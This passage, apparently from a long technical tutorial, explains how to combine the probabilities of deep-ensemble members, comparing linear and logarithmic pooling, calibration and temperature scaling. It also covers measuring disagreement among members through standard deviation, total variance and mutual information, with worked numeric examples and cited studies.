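| Logarithmic pool | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Both members give "fox" 0.30, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.64, because each member gives a very low probability to the other's most probable class. If a user merges "dog" and "wolf" into one class before pooling, both members give 0.70 to the merged class and 0.30 to "fox", and both pools return those same probabilities. Merging therefore lowers the logarithmic pool's probability for "fox" from 0.64 to 0.30 but leaves the linear pool's unchanged.

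McConway proved in 1981 that this invariance is equivalent to eventwise independence, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities of that event. He and, separately, Aczél and Wagner also showed that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Unanimity preservation means that when all members give the same forecast, the pool returns that forecast.

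Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for eventwise independence. A committee can split a large problem into separate questions, and nobody can change its answer to one question by adding others to the agenda. Neural networks have no agenda to manipulate, but their list of classes is often somewhat arbitrary. For example, someone may train an ensemble on dog breeds and later need only the probability of "dog". Eventwise independence is useful there because merging the breeds before or after averaging gives the same probability. It is irrelevant to a yes/no task, which has no classes to merge.

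### Updating on shared evidence

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which Madansky named external Bayesianity in 1964. If everyone receives the same new evidence, updating their probabilities before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled probability. Evidence that is four times as likely under "yes" as under "no" multiplies everyone's odds by four, which adds ln 4 to every logit and therefore to their average.

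Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and new evidence multiplies the odds by 4. Averaging their logits (the logarithmic pool) gives a probability of 0.25, which the evidence raises to 0.57. Updating each model first gives 0.31 and 0.80, and their logarithmic pool is also 0.57. Averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) gives 0.63 if one pools first and 0.55 if one updates first.

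The two orders disagree because the linear pool's weights were kept fixed. If the members are rival hypotheses, the new evidence also bears on which of them is right. It was more probable under the second member's forecast than under the first's, by a ratio of 2.5 to 1.3. Reweighting the updated forecasts in that proportion gives 0.63, the same as pooling first. A Bayesian who averages over hypotheses therefore gets the same answer in either order, provided that the weights are updated too.

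For models trained on the same data, external Bayesianity helps mainly when the same correction applies to all of them after training. Suppose half the patients in the training data had a disease, but only a tenth do in the clinic that uses the ensemble. If the patients are otherwise alike, the correction divides every model's odds of disease by nine. Correcting before pooling gives the same result as correcting after it if the ensemble averages logits, but not if it averages probabilities.

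Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence well. They favour the logarithmic pool when all the forecasters have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, which describes a deep ensemble reasonably well. Baccelli and Stewart add a Bayesian argument in *Support for geometric pooling*. A fully Bayesian observer would condition on the forecasts as data, and under restrictive assumptions this has the same consequences as logarithmic pooling.

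These arguments give the logarithmic pool some support but don't show that it predicts better. Dietrich and List's main worry about the fully Bayesian approach is that it needs a model of how forecasts relate to outcomes, and it is unclear where a group of people would get one. Machine learning has an advantage here because labelled validation examples show how the members' forecasts relate to the outcomes.

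### Why averaging loses calibration

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first, and two forecasters each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signals are independent given the true answer. Each forecaster then states a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 for "yes", and each is perfectly calibrated.

If both predictions are 0.8, the combined evidence is stronger than either signal alone. Each signal multiplies the odds of "yes" by four, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. The average and the logarithmic pool both stay at 0.8.

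| Forecasts | Share of cases | Average | Frequency of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

The average is underconfident, because its forecasts are too close to 0.5. Its squared error is still lower than either forecaster's, at 0.131 compared with 0.160. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with the true frequencies would lower the error to 0.118.

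The starting probability also matters. If "yes" had a probability of only 0.2 beforehand, two separate pieces of evidence, each enough to raise it to 0.8, would together raise it to 0.985. If it was already 0.8, two forecasts of 0.8 would add no new evidence, and the answer should stay at 0.8. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies. This is why *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes combining the forecasters' information, instead of their forecasts, as ideal but seldom feasible.

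The loss of calibration does not depend on separate evidence. If member m is calibrated, the average of y·p_m over all cases equals the average of p_m², where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The ambiguity, the variance across members, is the mean of the p_m² minus p̄². Writing E for an average over cases, one gets

E[y·p̄] − E[p̄²] = E[ambiguity]

The left side would be zero if the mean were calibrated, so the mean of calibrated members is calibrated only if they always agree. When they disagree, a straight-line fit of outcomes to the mean forecast has a slope of 1 + E[ambiguity]/Var(p̄), whereas a calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. Outcome frequencies therefore tend to be farther from the base rate than the forecasts are. In the example the slope is 1.47, so a forecast 0.30 above the base rate corresponds to a frequency 0.44 above it.

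Ranjan and Gneiting published the general result for yes/no events in 2010, building on 1995 work by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. Hora had proved in 2004 that any non-trivial mixture of two calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is uncalibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* also finds that the arithmetic mean is underconfident, but disputes the common explanation that the mean counts the forecasters' shared information too many times.

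Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an extreme example of two calibrated scores whose average is not calibrated. Each score takes the values 0.25 and 0.75. "Yes" never occurs when both are 0.25 and always occurs when both are 0.75, so the average is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. In a simulation, they also fitted two logistic regressions, each using only one of two relevant measurements. Each model was nearly calibrated, but their average was much less so.

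One remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is almost exactly what the two forecasters need. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that one can estimate the parameters and the weights together by maximum likelihood, and that the method works for both calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) reports that the method is still less widely used than the plain linear pool.

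### Models that share their data

Unlike the two forecasters, two networks trained on the same data do not have separate signals. An exact copy of a network adds no information, so if the original gives 0.8 and is calibrated, the pooled forecast should also be 0.8. Multiplying the odds as if the copy were new evidence would give 0.94, and doing so with five identical networks would give 0.999.

Networks trained from different seeds differ because of their random initial weights and data orders, which contain no information about the case. Although the seeds are independent, the networks all base their forecasts on the same training set and input. When five of them agree on 0.8, this mainly shows that the training procedure reliably produces 0.8.

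The algebra above still applies, so the average of calibrated networks from different seeds is somewhat underconfident. A calibrated network's forecasts are moderate enough to account for their own random error. Averaging removes part of that error, so the averaged forecasts are more moderate than they should be. The effect is small if the networks mostly agree. With an average ambiguity of 0.005 and a variance of 0.15 in the mean forecast, the slope is only 1.03.

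Individual networks are often overconfident, so averaging their probabilities, which lowers confidence, tends to improve calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan give the same explanation for the success of linear pools with overconfident forecasts.

Whether to average probabilities or logits also depends on why the models disagree. Suppose that three networks have logits of 1, 3 and 5, and that the differences are noise around a correct logit of 3. Averaging the logits gives the correct probability, 0.95, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.89. If the data instead leave the answer open, and 1, 3 and 5 are rival hypotheses that are equally likely to be right, then 0.89 is the correct forecast. You can't tell from the three logits alone which case applies.

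### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017, divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T. With T = 2, a logit of 2 becomes 1, so a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Temperatures below 1 make forecasts more extreme. Practitioners usually choose the T with the lowest log loss on held-out validation examples.

An ensemble offers several places to apply it. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, distinguish three:

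- Each member gets its own temperature, chosen for that member alone, before averaging.
- All members share one temperature before averaging, chosen to minimise the loss of the ensemble's average.
- The ensemble gets one temperature after averaging.

When logits are averaged, a shared temperature gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging. When probabilities are averaged, the order matters, because scaling beforehand can change the predicted class and scaling afterwards never does. For example, if three binary classifiers give the positive class probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.43 and the ensemble predicts the negative class. Applying a temperature of 0.25 to each member first raises the mean to 0.56, which changes the prediction to the positive class.

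Tuning each member separately is easiest, but the aim is to calibrate the ensemble. Wu and Gales showed in 2021 that an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident, as the algebra predicts. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared separate and joint tuning on four classification tasks (images, graphs, tables and text). Joint tuning generally performed as well as separate tuning or better, though the size of the gain varied a lot between tasks and measures. The benefits were clear for temperature scaling and early stopping (ending training when validation performance stops improving), and more mixed for weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Applying a shared temperature before averaging worked about as well as applying one afterwards.

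Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, had reached much the same result on that last point. They trained two kinds of image classifier in many sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and combined them into ensembles of different sizes. Scaling before averaging was better in most cases, but only slightly. Even large ensembles needed calibration. The best temperature was above 1 for some combinations of data and network and below 1 for others, so one can't assume that an ensemble is overconfident or that averaging has made it underconfident.

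Joint tuning requires validation examples that no member trained on, but cross-validation holds out different data for each member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose held-out sets that partly overlap as a compromise.

Flexible recalibration methods can also make predictions worse when data are scarce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged a logistic regression and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on a data set of German credit applications, then fitted a smooth increasing curve to recalibrate the average. The average's log loss on test cases rose from 0.52 to 0.75. Recalibrating the logistic regression alone in the same way lowered its loss from 0.73 to 0.55. Temperature scaling is less likely to cause this problem because it estimates only one number.

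### Experiments with dissimilar members

The pools should differ most when the members are unlike each other. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, paired a standard classifier with a "robust" one, trained or adapted to stay accurate on unfamiliar data. They proved that adding the two models' logits gives the lowest error rate of any way of combining their outputs if both models are calibrated, their outputs are independent given the true class, and the classes are equally common. The 16/17 calculation is a special case of this result. Adding the logits always favours the same class as averaging them, but gives a more confident prediction.

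Their experiments on 14 data sets showed no clear advantage for averaging logits. When the test data resembled the training data, the two methods were almost equally accurate. On unfamiliar data, averaging logits did better in some cases and averaging probabilities in others.

| Unfamiliar test data | Calibrated first? | Accuracy, averaged logits | Accuracy, averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
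| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | No | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| DomainNet (photographs, after training on sketches) | No | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| DomainNet | Yes | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| iWildCam (animals at new camera sites) | No | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| LandCover (satellite data from Africa) | Yes | 61.2% | 60.8% |

Kumar and colleagues chose to average probabilities because this was a little more reliable on unfamiliar data. On ImageNet-R, averaging probabilities reached 77.5% accuracy, which was no better than the robust model alone. Averaging logits did worse because the less accurate standard model lowered the ensemble's accuracy.

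They explain that this can happen because multiplying all of a model's logits by a large number leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes an average of logits depend almost entirely on that model. Calibrating the members first limits this problem. It also raised the mean accuracy of averaged probabilities on unfamiliar data, across the 14 data sets, from 73.1% to 74.7%. According to Kumar and colleagues, earlier work found no such benefit when the members differed mostly in their seeds. Such members tend to be miscalibrated to a similar degree.

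Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, found a clearer advantage for logits. The members of their ensembles receive different kinds of input, such as the sound or the picture from a recording. They compared ensembles of two to eight members on CREMA-D, a small audio-visual data set. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every size, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities was the least accurate. Calibrating the audio and video networks separately before averaging their probabilities gave results in between.

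They also measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to larger groups. In their partly artificial ImageNet task, each test case was a pair of different photographs from the same class, with one network for each photograph. The table shows the errors for ensembles of two.

| Task and training data of the two members | Error of each member alone | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
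|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs, 3% and 97% of the images | 0.334, 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.216 |
| ImageNet pairs, 50% and 50% | 0.117, 0.117 | 0.024 | 0.121 |
| CREMA-D, all audio and all video | 0.243, 0.141 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| CREMA-D, all audio and 10% of video | 0.243, 0.344 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| CREMA-D, all audio and 33% of video | 0.243, 0.474 | 0.260 | 0.128 |

The ImageNet pairs come close to the case of separate evidence, because two photographs of the same kind of object can each provide their own clues. Averaged probabilities should therefore be underconfident on these pairs. Averaged logits should be too if the members are calibrated, but if the members are overconfident, their overconfidence may offset this. That would explain the low calibration error for averaged logits, though calibration error alone does not show whether predictions are overconfident or underconfident.

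In the last two rows, where the video network had little training data and was badly miscalibrated, averaging probabilities gave better calibration than averaging logits. This fits the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, since an overconfident member has more influence on an average of logits.

### Choosing a pool

Averaging probabilities is the safer default when some members may be very overconfident, because each member can shift the average by only a limited amount. It also suits tasks in which missing a rare outcome is a serious error, or in which users will merge classes later. If the members represent rival hypotheses, the rules of probability require averaging their probabilities.

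Averaging logits is best justified when the members' confidence is on a comparable scale and they either differ by noise around a common logit or have partly separate evidence. When the evidence is partly separate, a temperature fitted after averaging can make up for the evidence that an average ignores. For the two forecasters who both state 0.8, the average logit is 1.39, and a temperature of 0.5 doubles it to 2.77, which gives the correct probability of 0.94. For two copies of one calibrated network, the best temperature is 1. We can therefore use validation data to choose how far to sharpen the forecast, without guessing how much evidence the members share.

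## The standard deviation across members

Neither way of averaging shows how far apart the members' predictions were, since both give 0.5 on inputs A, B and D. The most common measure of this disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities, or the spread for short.

### One input and one class

For one input and one class, with member probabilities p_1, …, p_M and mean p̄, the spread is

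s = √[(1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²]

The expression under the root is the ambiguity, so s is the square root of the amount by which averaging reduces the squared error. On input B the ambiguity is 0.08, so s is 0.283.

Many textbooks divide by M − 1 instead of M.

| Input | Ensemble mean | s, divisor M | s, divisor M − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.283 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
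| D | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.079 |

Dividing by M gives the spread of the ensemble itself, and the equations below hold exactly only with this divisor. Dividing by M − 1 treats the five networks as a sample and estimates the spread across all networks from the same training recipe. Five values lie a little closer to their own mean than to the mean of that larger population, and dividing by M − 1 corrects the variance for this on average.

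With five members, dividing by M − 1 instead of M makes every spread about 12% larger, so the inputs with the largest spread stay the same. The choice does matter when someone copies a threshold from one program to another, because NumPy divides by M by default and PyTorch by M − 1. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) uses M − 1 and adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, under the square root. Its method divides by the spread, so the constant prevents division by zero when all members agree.

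### Several classes

In a yes/no task, the standard deviation across members is the same for both classes, because each member's probability of "no" is one minus its probability of "yes". With K classes there are K standard deviations, one per class, but users often want a single number.

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, members' probabilities | 0.60 from all five | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
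| Photograph 1, spread | 0 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Photograph 2, members' probabilities | 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20 from all five |
| Photograph 2, spread | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0 |

The simplest choice is the standard deviation of the probability for the top class, the one with the highest mean. It is 0 for the first photograph and 0.114 for the second. This measures how closely the members agree on the displayed probability, but it ignores their differences over wolf and fox in the first photograph.

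The mean of the three spreads is 0.076 for both photographs. This mean depends heavily on the number of classes. If the members disagreed as they do on input B, but about two classes out of 1,000, the mean spread would be only 0.0006, because the other 998 classes would contribute nothing.

Adding up the class variances avoids this dilution. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) uses the sum as its measure of epistemic uncertainty and gives the range as 0 to (K − 1)/K. The square root of the sum is 0.161 for both photographs. For the dispute over two classes, it is 0.40 whether the task has two classes or 1,000. In a yes/no task this root is √2 times s, so published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

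Neither overall measure distinguishes the two photographs, and whether a measure should do so depends on its use. Gillis and colleagues argue that only the two leading classes matter when deciding whether to trust a prediction or send it for review. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, let the user weight each class variance before adding, and recommend looking at the classes separately when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, a doctor may care mostly about the one subtype of a disease that calls for an expensive treatment. In one of their examples, a handwritten digit might be a 2, a 4 or a 6, and the members roughly agreed on the probability of a 4 but not on those of a 2 or a 6. Sale and colleagues suggest that more training images of 2s and 6s could help in this case.

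### The law of total variance

The spread is also one part of the variance of the outcome. Let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If "yes" has probability p, the mean of y is p, and because y² equals y, the variance of y is p − p², or p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when the outcome is certain.

The ensemble mean therefore implies a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), while each member implies its own, p_m(1 − p_m). To relate them, start with the members' average:

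(1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) = p̄ − (1/M) Σ p_m²

The average of the squares is p̄² + s², which is only the definition of s² rearranged. Substituting it gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + s²

On input B the members' own variances are 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, with an average of 0.17.

| Input | p̄(1 − p̄) | Members' average p(1 − p) | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
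| C | 0.0384 | 0.0374 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

This is a case of the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the law to networks that predict numbers. They also gave a version that uses entropies, in which the last term is the mutual information. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) credits the yes/no form to Kwon and colleagues (2020).

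### Why the last term counts as epistemic

Suppose again that one of the five members is drawn at random and the outcome then follows that member's probability. On input B, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 for someone who does not know which member was drawn, and 0.17 on average for someone who does. Learning more about the members cannot lower the 0.17, because the outcome still varies once the member is known. The difference, 0.08, is due to not knowing which member is right. Sale and colleagues describe it as the expected reduction in squared error from learning the true probability.

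Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as data accumulate. Depeweg and colleagues point out that more data typically narrow the posterior over the weights, and so also reduce the variance of the predictions drawn from it. The coin of unknown bias is an example. Before the first toss, with every bias equally plausible, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 = 0.167 + 0.083, where the second term is the epistemic part and is close to the 0.08 of input B. After eight heads in ten tosses, the variance is 0.188 = 0.173 + 0.014. After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, the epistemic part is below 0.0002, while the other part is still about 0.19.

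The equation holds for any five numbers between 0 and 1. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also require the members to represent the plausible true probabilities in the right proportions, which trained networks do only roughly.

### Predicting a number

A classifier's probability comes with a variance of its own, p(1 − p). When the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a network that outputs only its best guess gives no indication of the noise around that guess. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore have each member output a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². They train it to minimise, apart from a constant,

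½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A large σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithm term on every example. For a single example, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar examples the network learns roughly how large its errors are.

With μ̄ as the average of the members' means, the ensemble's total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) proves the same decomposition for a general distribution over networks. If five members predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the average variance is 9 and the variance of the means is 2. The total variance is 11, so the total standard deviation is 3.3 degrees. Depeweg and colleagues take such square roots to get back to the original units, but only the variances add up. The separate standard deviations are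 3 and 1.4 degrees, which sum to 4.4 instead of 3.3.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which makes quantiles easy to compute. The normal distribution approximates the mixture poorly when the members' predictions form two distant clusters, because its peak falls between them, where every member assigns low probability.

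Some ensembles leave out the noise term. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, uses members that output no variance. It warns against reading their spread as the total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval. In the temperature example, treating the spread as the total uncertainty would mean reporting 1.4 degrees instead of 3.3.

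### Quantities often mistaken for the spread

The standard error of the ensemble mean is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation across members, computed with the divisor M − 1. On input B it is 0.316/√5, or 0.14. It estimates how much the mean would change if someone trained five new networks, and its square estimates σ²/M, the amount by which a finite ensemble's expected squared error exceeds that of an infinite one. Adding members shrinks the standard error toward zero, but s settles near a fixed value because new networks disagree with the others about as much as the earlier ones did. With 100 members that differ as much as those on input B, the standard error would be about 0.03 and s still about 0.3. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes the standard deviation as a measure of the dispersion of the data and the standard error as a measure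 of the precision of the mean.

When a paper reports "0.50 ± 0.14" without naming the second number, readers have to guess whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Even a standard error is hard to interpret with few members. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* notes that the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. With five observations, it is about a 63% interval.

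The total standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is √(p̄(1 − p̄)), which is 0.5 on inputs A, B and D. It depends only on the mean, so reporting it next to the mean adds no information. In "0.50 ± 0.28", the 0.28 measures how far the members' probabilities lie from 0.50, so the expression is not a range for the outcome, which will be either 0 or 1.

A single member's predicted noise, √(p_m(1 − p_m)) or σ_m, is different from the standard deviation across members. A network can predict very little noise for an input where other networks, trained equally well, predict just as little noise but a different outcome. McAfee and Barnes observe that climate researchers commonly treat a network's predicted noise as its confidence. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular alternation of warm and cool phases in the tropical Pacific. Forecasts through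 the northern spring are harder for every known kind of model, physical or statistical. A network may be correct to predict more noise for these forecasts, and its lower accuracy on them does not show that a better-informed model exists.

The last of these quantities, the standard deviation of test accuracy between training runs, can be tiny while the members disagree sharply on individual inputs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one network design 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Yet only 36% of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. The two outcomes were almost independent, since 21.8% of runs got both images right and full independence would predict 22.0%. Nearly independent errors like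 these largely cancel over 10,000 test images.

Even the 0.15 points overstate how much the runs differ in quality. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.03 points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. But fine-tuning BERT-Large, an older language model, produced real differences of about two points between seeds, and networks trained on ImageNet varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images.

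Variation in accuracy matters when comparing training recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and the benchmark scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. This is a reason not to declare one recipe better after a single run of each, but the variation in scores doesn't show which questions the runs answer differently.

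### How precisely a few members determine the spread

Five members give only a rough estimate of how much networks trained the same way disagree on an input. If the members' probabilities are roughly normal draws, the relative error of s is about 1/√(2(M − 1)). The intervals below are from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, and apply to the standard deviation computed with divisor M − 1.

| Members | Relative error of s | 95% interval for the true value |
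|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69s to 1.83s |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84s to 1.25s |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88s to 1.16s |

With five members, the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much less than 60% of the estimate, but it could be nearly three times the estimate, because the predictions of five networks can easily be close together by chance. A small spread across five members is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

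Comparisons between inputs are also unreliable. If two inputs have the same true spread and their draws are independent, one estimate will be at least twice the other about one time in five. A fourfold difference, like the one between B and D, would occur only about one time in fifty.

A system that must act on a single case has good reason to use more members. Errors in the standard deviation matter less when the aim is only to rank many inputs, because they add noise to the ranking without favouring any particular input. This may be why a small ensemble did well in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), where epistemic estimates from four models were generally about as useful as estimates from ten on multiple-choice questions. The aleatoric estimates kept improving for longer as models were added.

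Dividing by M can mislead when comparing ensembles of different sizes. McAfee and Barnes found that their epistemic uncertainty rose with ensemble size, in step with forecasting skill, which levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. With divisor M, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M) times its value in an infinite ensemble, or 80% of that value with five members, 90% with ten and 95% with twenty. The divisor alone would therefore produce a rise of that shape, even if the networks in larger ensembles disagreed with each other exactly as much as those in smaller ones.

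### The upper bound

On input B the interval for the true spread would run from 0.19 to 0.91, but no set of probabilities has a spread of 0.91. Since p_m(1 − p_m) is never negative, the law of total variance implies

s² ≤ p̄(1 − p̄)

The two sides are equal only if every member gives either 0 or 1. The spread therefore cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches only when half the members give 0 and half give 1. This makes the normal approximation unreliable when the spread is large. It is also unreliable when the mean is near 0 or 1, because the members' probabilities then cluster near that limit.

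The limit tightens as the mean approaches 0 or 1, and whether this is a defect depends on what the spread is used for. With a mean of 0.04, as on input C, s can be at most 0.196, and with a mean of 0.01 it can be at most 0.0995. The spread on C is 16% of its maximum and the spread on D is 14%, although D's spread is more than twice as large in absolute terms.

### Probabilities or logits

One can also take the standard deviation of the members' logits, and for C and D this reverses the order.

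| Input | Spread of probabilities | Spread of logits |
|---|---|---|
| C: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.79 |
| D: 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.29 |

When members' predictions are close together, the spread of their probabilities is roughly p̄(1 − p̄) times the spread of their logits. This factor is 0.25 for D but only 0.038 for C, so the same spread of logits produces a spread of probabilities more than six times smaller on C than on D. The logit scale reflects the fact that the highest probability is ten times the lowest on C but only one and a half times the lowest on D.

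The same thing happens when we correct for a change in base rates. Dividing every member's odds on input D by nine, as for the clinic with fewer sick patients, lowers all five logits by the same amount, so their standard deviation stays at 0.29. The mean probability falls to 0.10, and the standard deviation of the probabilities falls from 0.071 to 0.026, although the members disagree about the evidence as much as before.

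Logits also have drawbacks. As in the logarithmic pool, one nearly certain member can dominate the result, although hardly any decision depends on whether it gives 0.9999 or 0.999999. With several classes, only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the comparison has to use those differences. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) uses one such difference, the logit gap, because runs with nearly the same test accuracy can still differ considerably in the outputs that determine their decisions.

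Which scale is more informative depends on the decision threshold. If missing a disease is 20 times as harmful as a needless treatment, treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. On input D all five members give probabilities far above this threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. On input C four members give probabilities below the threshold and one gives a probability above it, so the decision depends on which member is used, even though the spread of their probabilities is only 0.032.

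## The entropy decomposition and its relation to the standard deviation

Much of the machine-learning literature measures disagreement with entropy instead of variance. It splits the entropy of the ensemble mean into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, which is the mutual information. When the members nearly agree, the mutual information is about half the sum of the class variances, each divided by the mean probability of its class. Dividing by the mean probability gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes, so the mutual information can rank two inputs in the opposite order from the standard deviation, as it does for inputs C and D.

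### Splitting the predictive entropy

The entropy of the ensemble mean, H(p̄), is the predictive entropy. The average of the members' own entropies is the expected entropy. The mutual information is the difference:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

On input B, the members' entropies are 0.325, 0.611, 0.693, 0.611 and 0.325, which average 0.513. The mean forecast of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.180.

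| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.0116 |
| D | 0.693 | 0.683 | 0.0101 |

These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report bits instead, and the 0.180 nats on B equal 0.260 bits.

Entropy is concave, meaning its graph bends the opposite way from a convex function's, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of the average is at least as large as the average entropy. The mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities, as they do on A. It also can't exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, so it must be small if the ensemble mean is nearly certain.

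The reasoning behind the names is the same as for the variance. If one of the five members is right and nobody knows which, a forecaster who states the mean on B should expect a log loss of 0.693. Someone who learned which member was right would expect 0.513 on average, and the difference is the extra loss expected from not knowing. Depeweg and colleagues therefore call the three quantities total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

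Calling the two parts epistemic and aleatoric depends on the same assumptions as before. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the model class are well specified. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The aleatoric part is an average of the members' entropies. On B it is 0.513, but the uncertainty that would remain is 0.325 if member 1 is right and 0.693 if member 3 is. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that this average, the expected entropy, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

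### The average divergence from the mean

The mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their mean. To show this, write out both entropies:

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln p_mk − Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k

Since p̄_k is the average of the p_mk, the last sum equals (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k. Combining the logarithms gives

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

The inner sum is the divergence for member m, which is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from stating the mean when member m is right. Wimmer and colleagues call the average of these divergences by its usual name for a finite ensemble, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

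This form shows how much each member contributes. On B, the divergences are 0.368, 0.082, 0, 0.082 and 0.368, so members 1 and 5 account for 82% of the total. On C, member 5 accounts for 58% of the mutual information but 72% of the variance.

### The information in a label

The mutual information has a third meaning, which explains its name. It is how much one would expect to learn about which member is right by seeing the input's true label.

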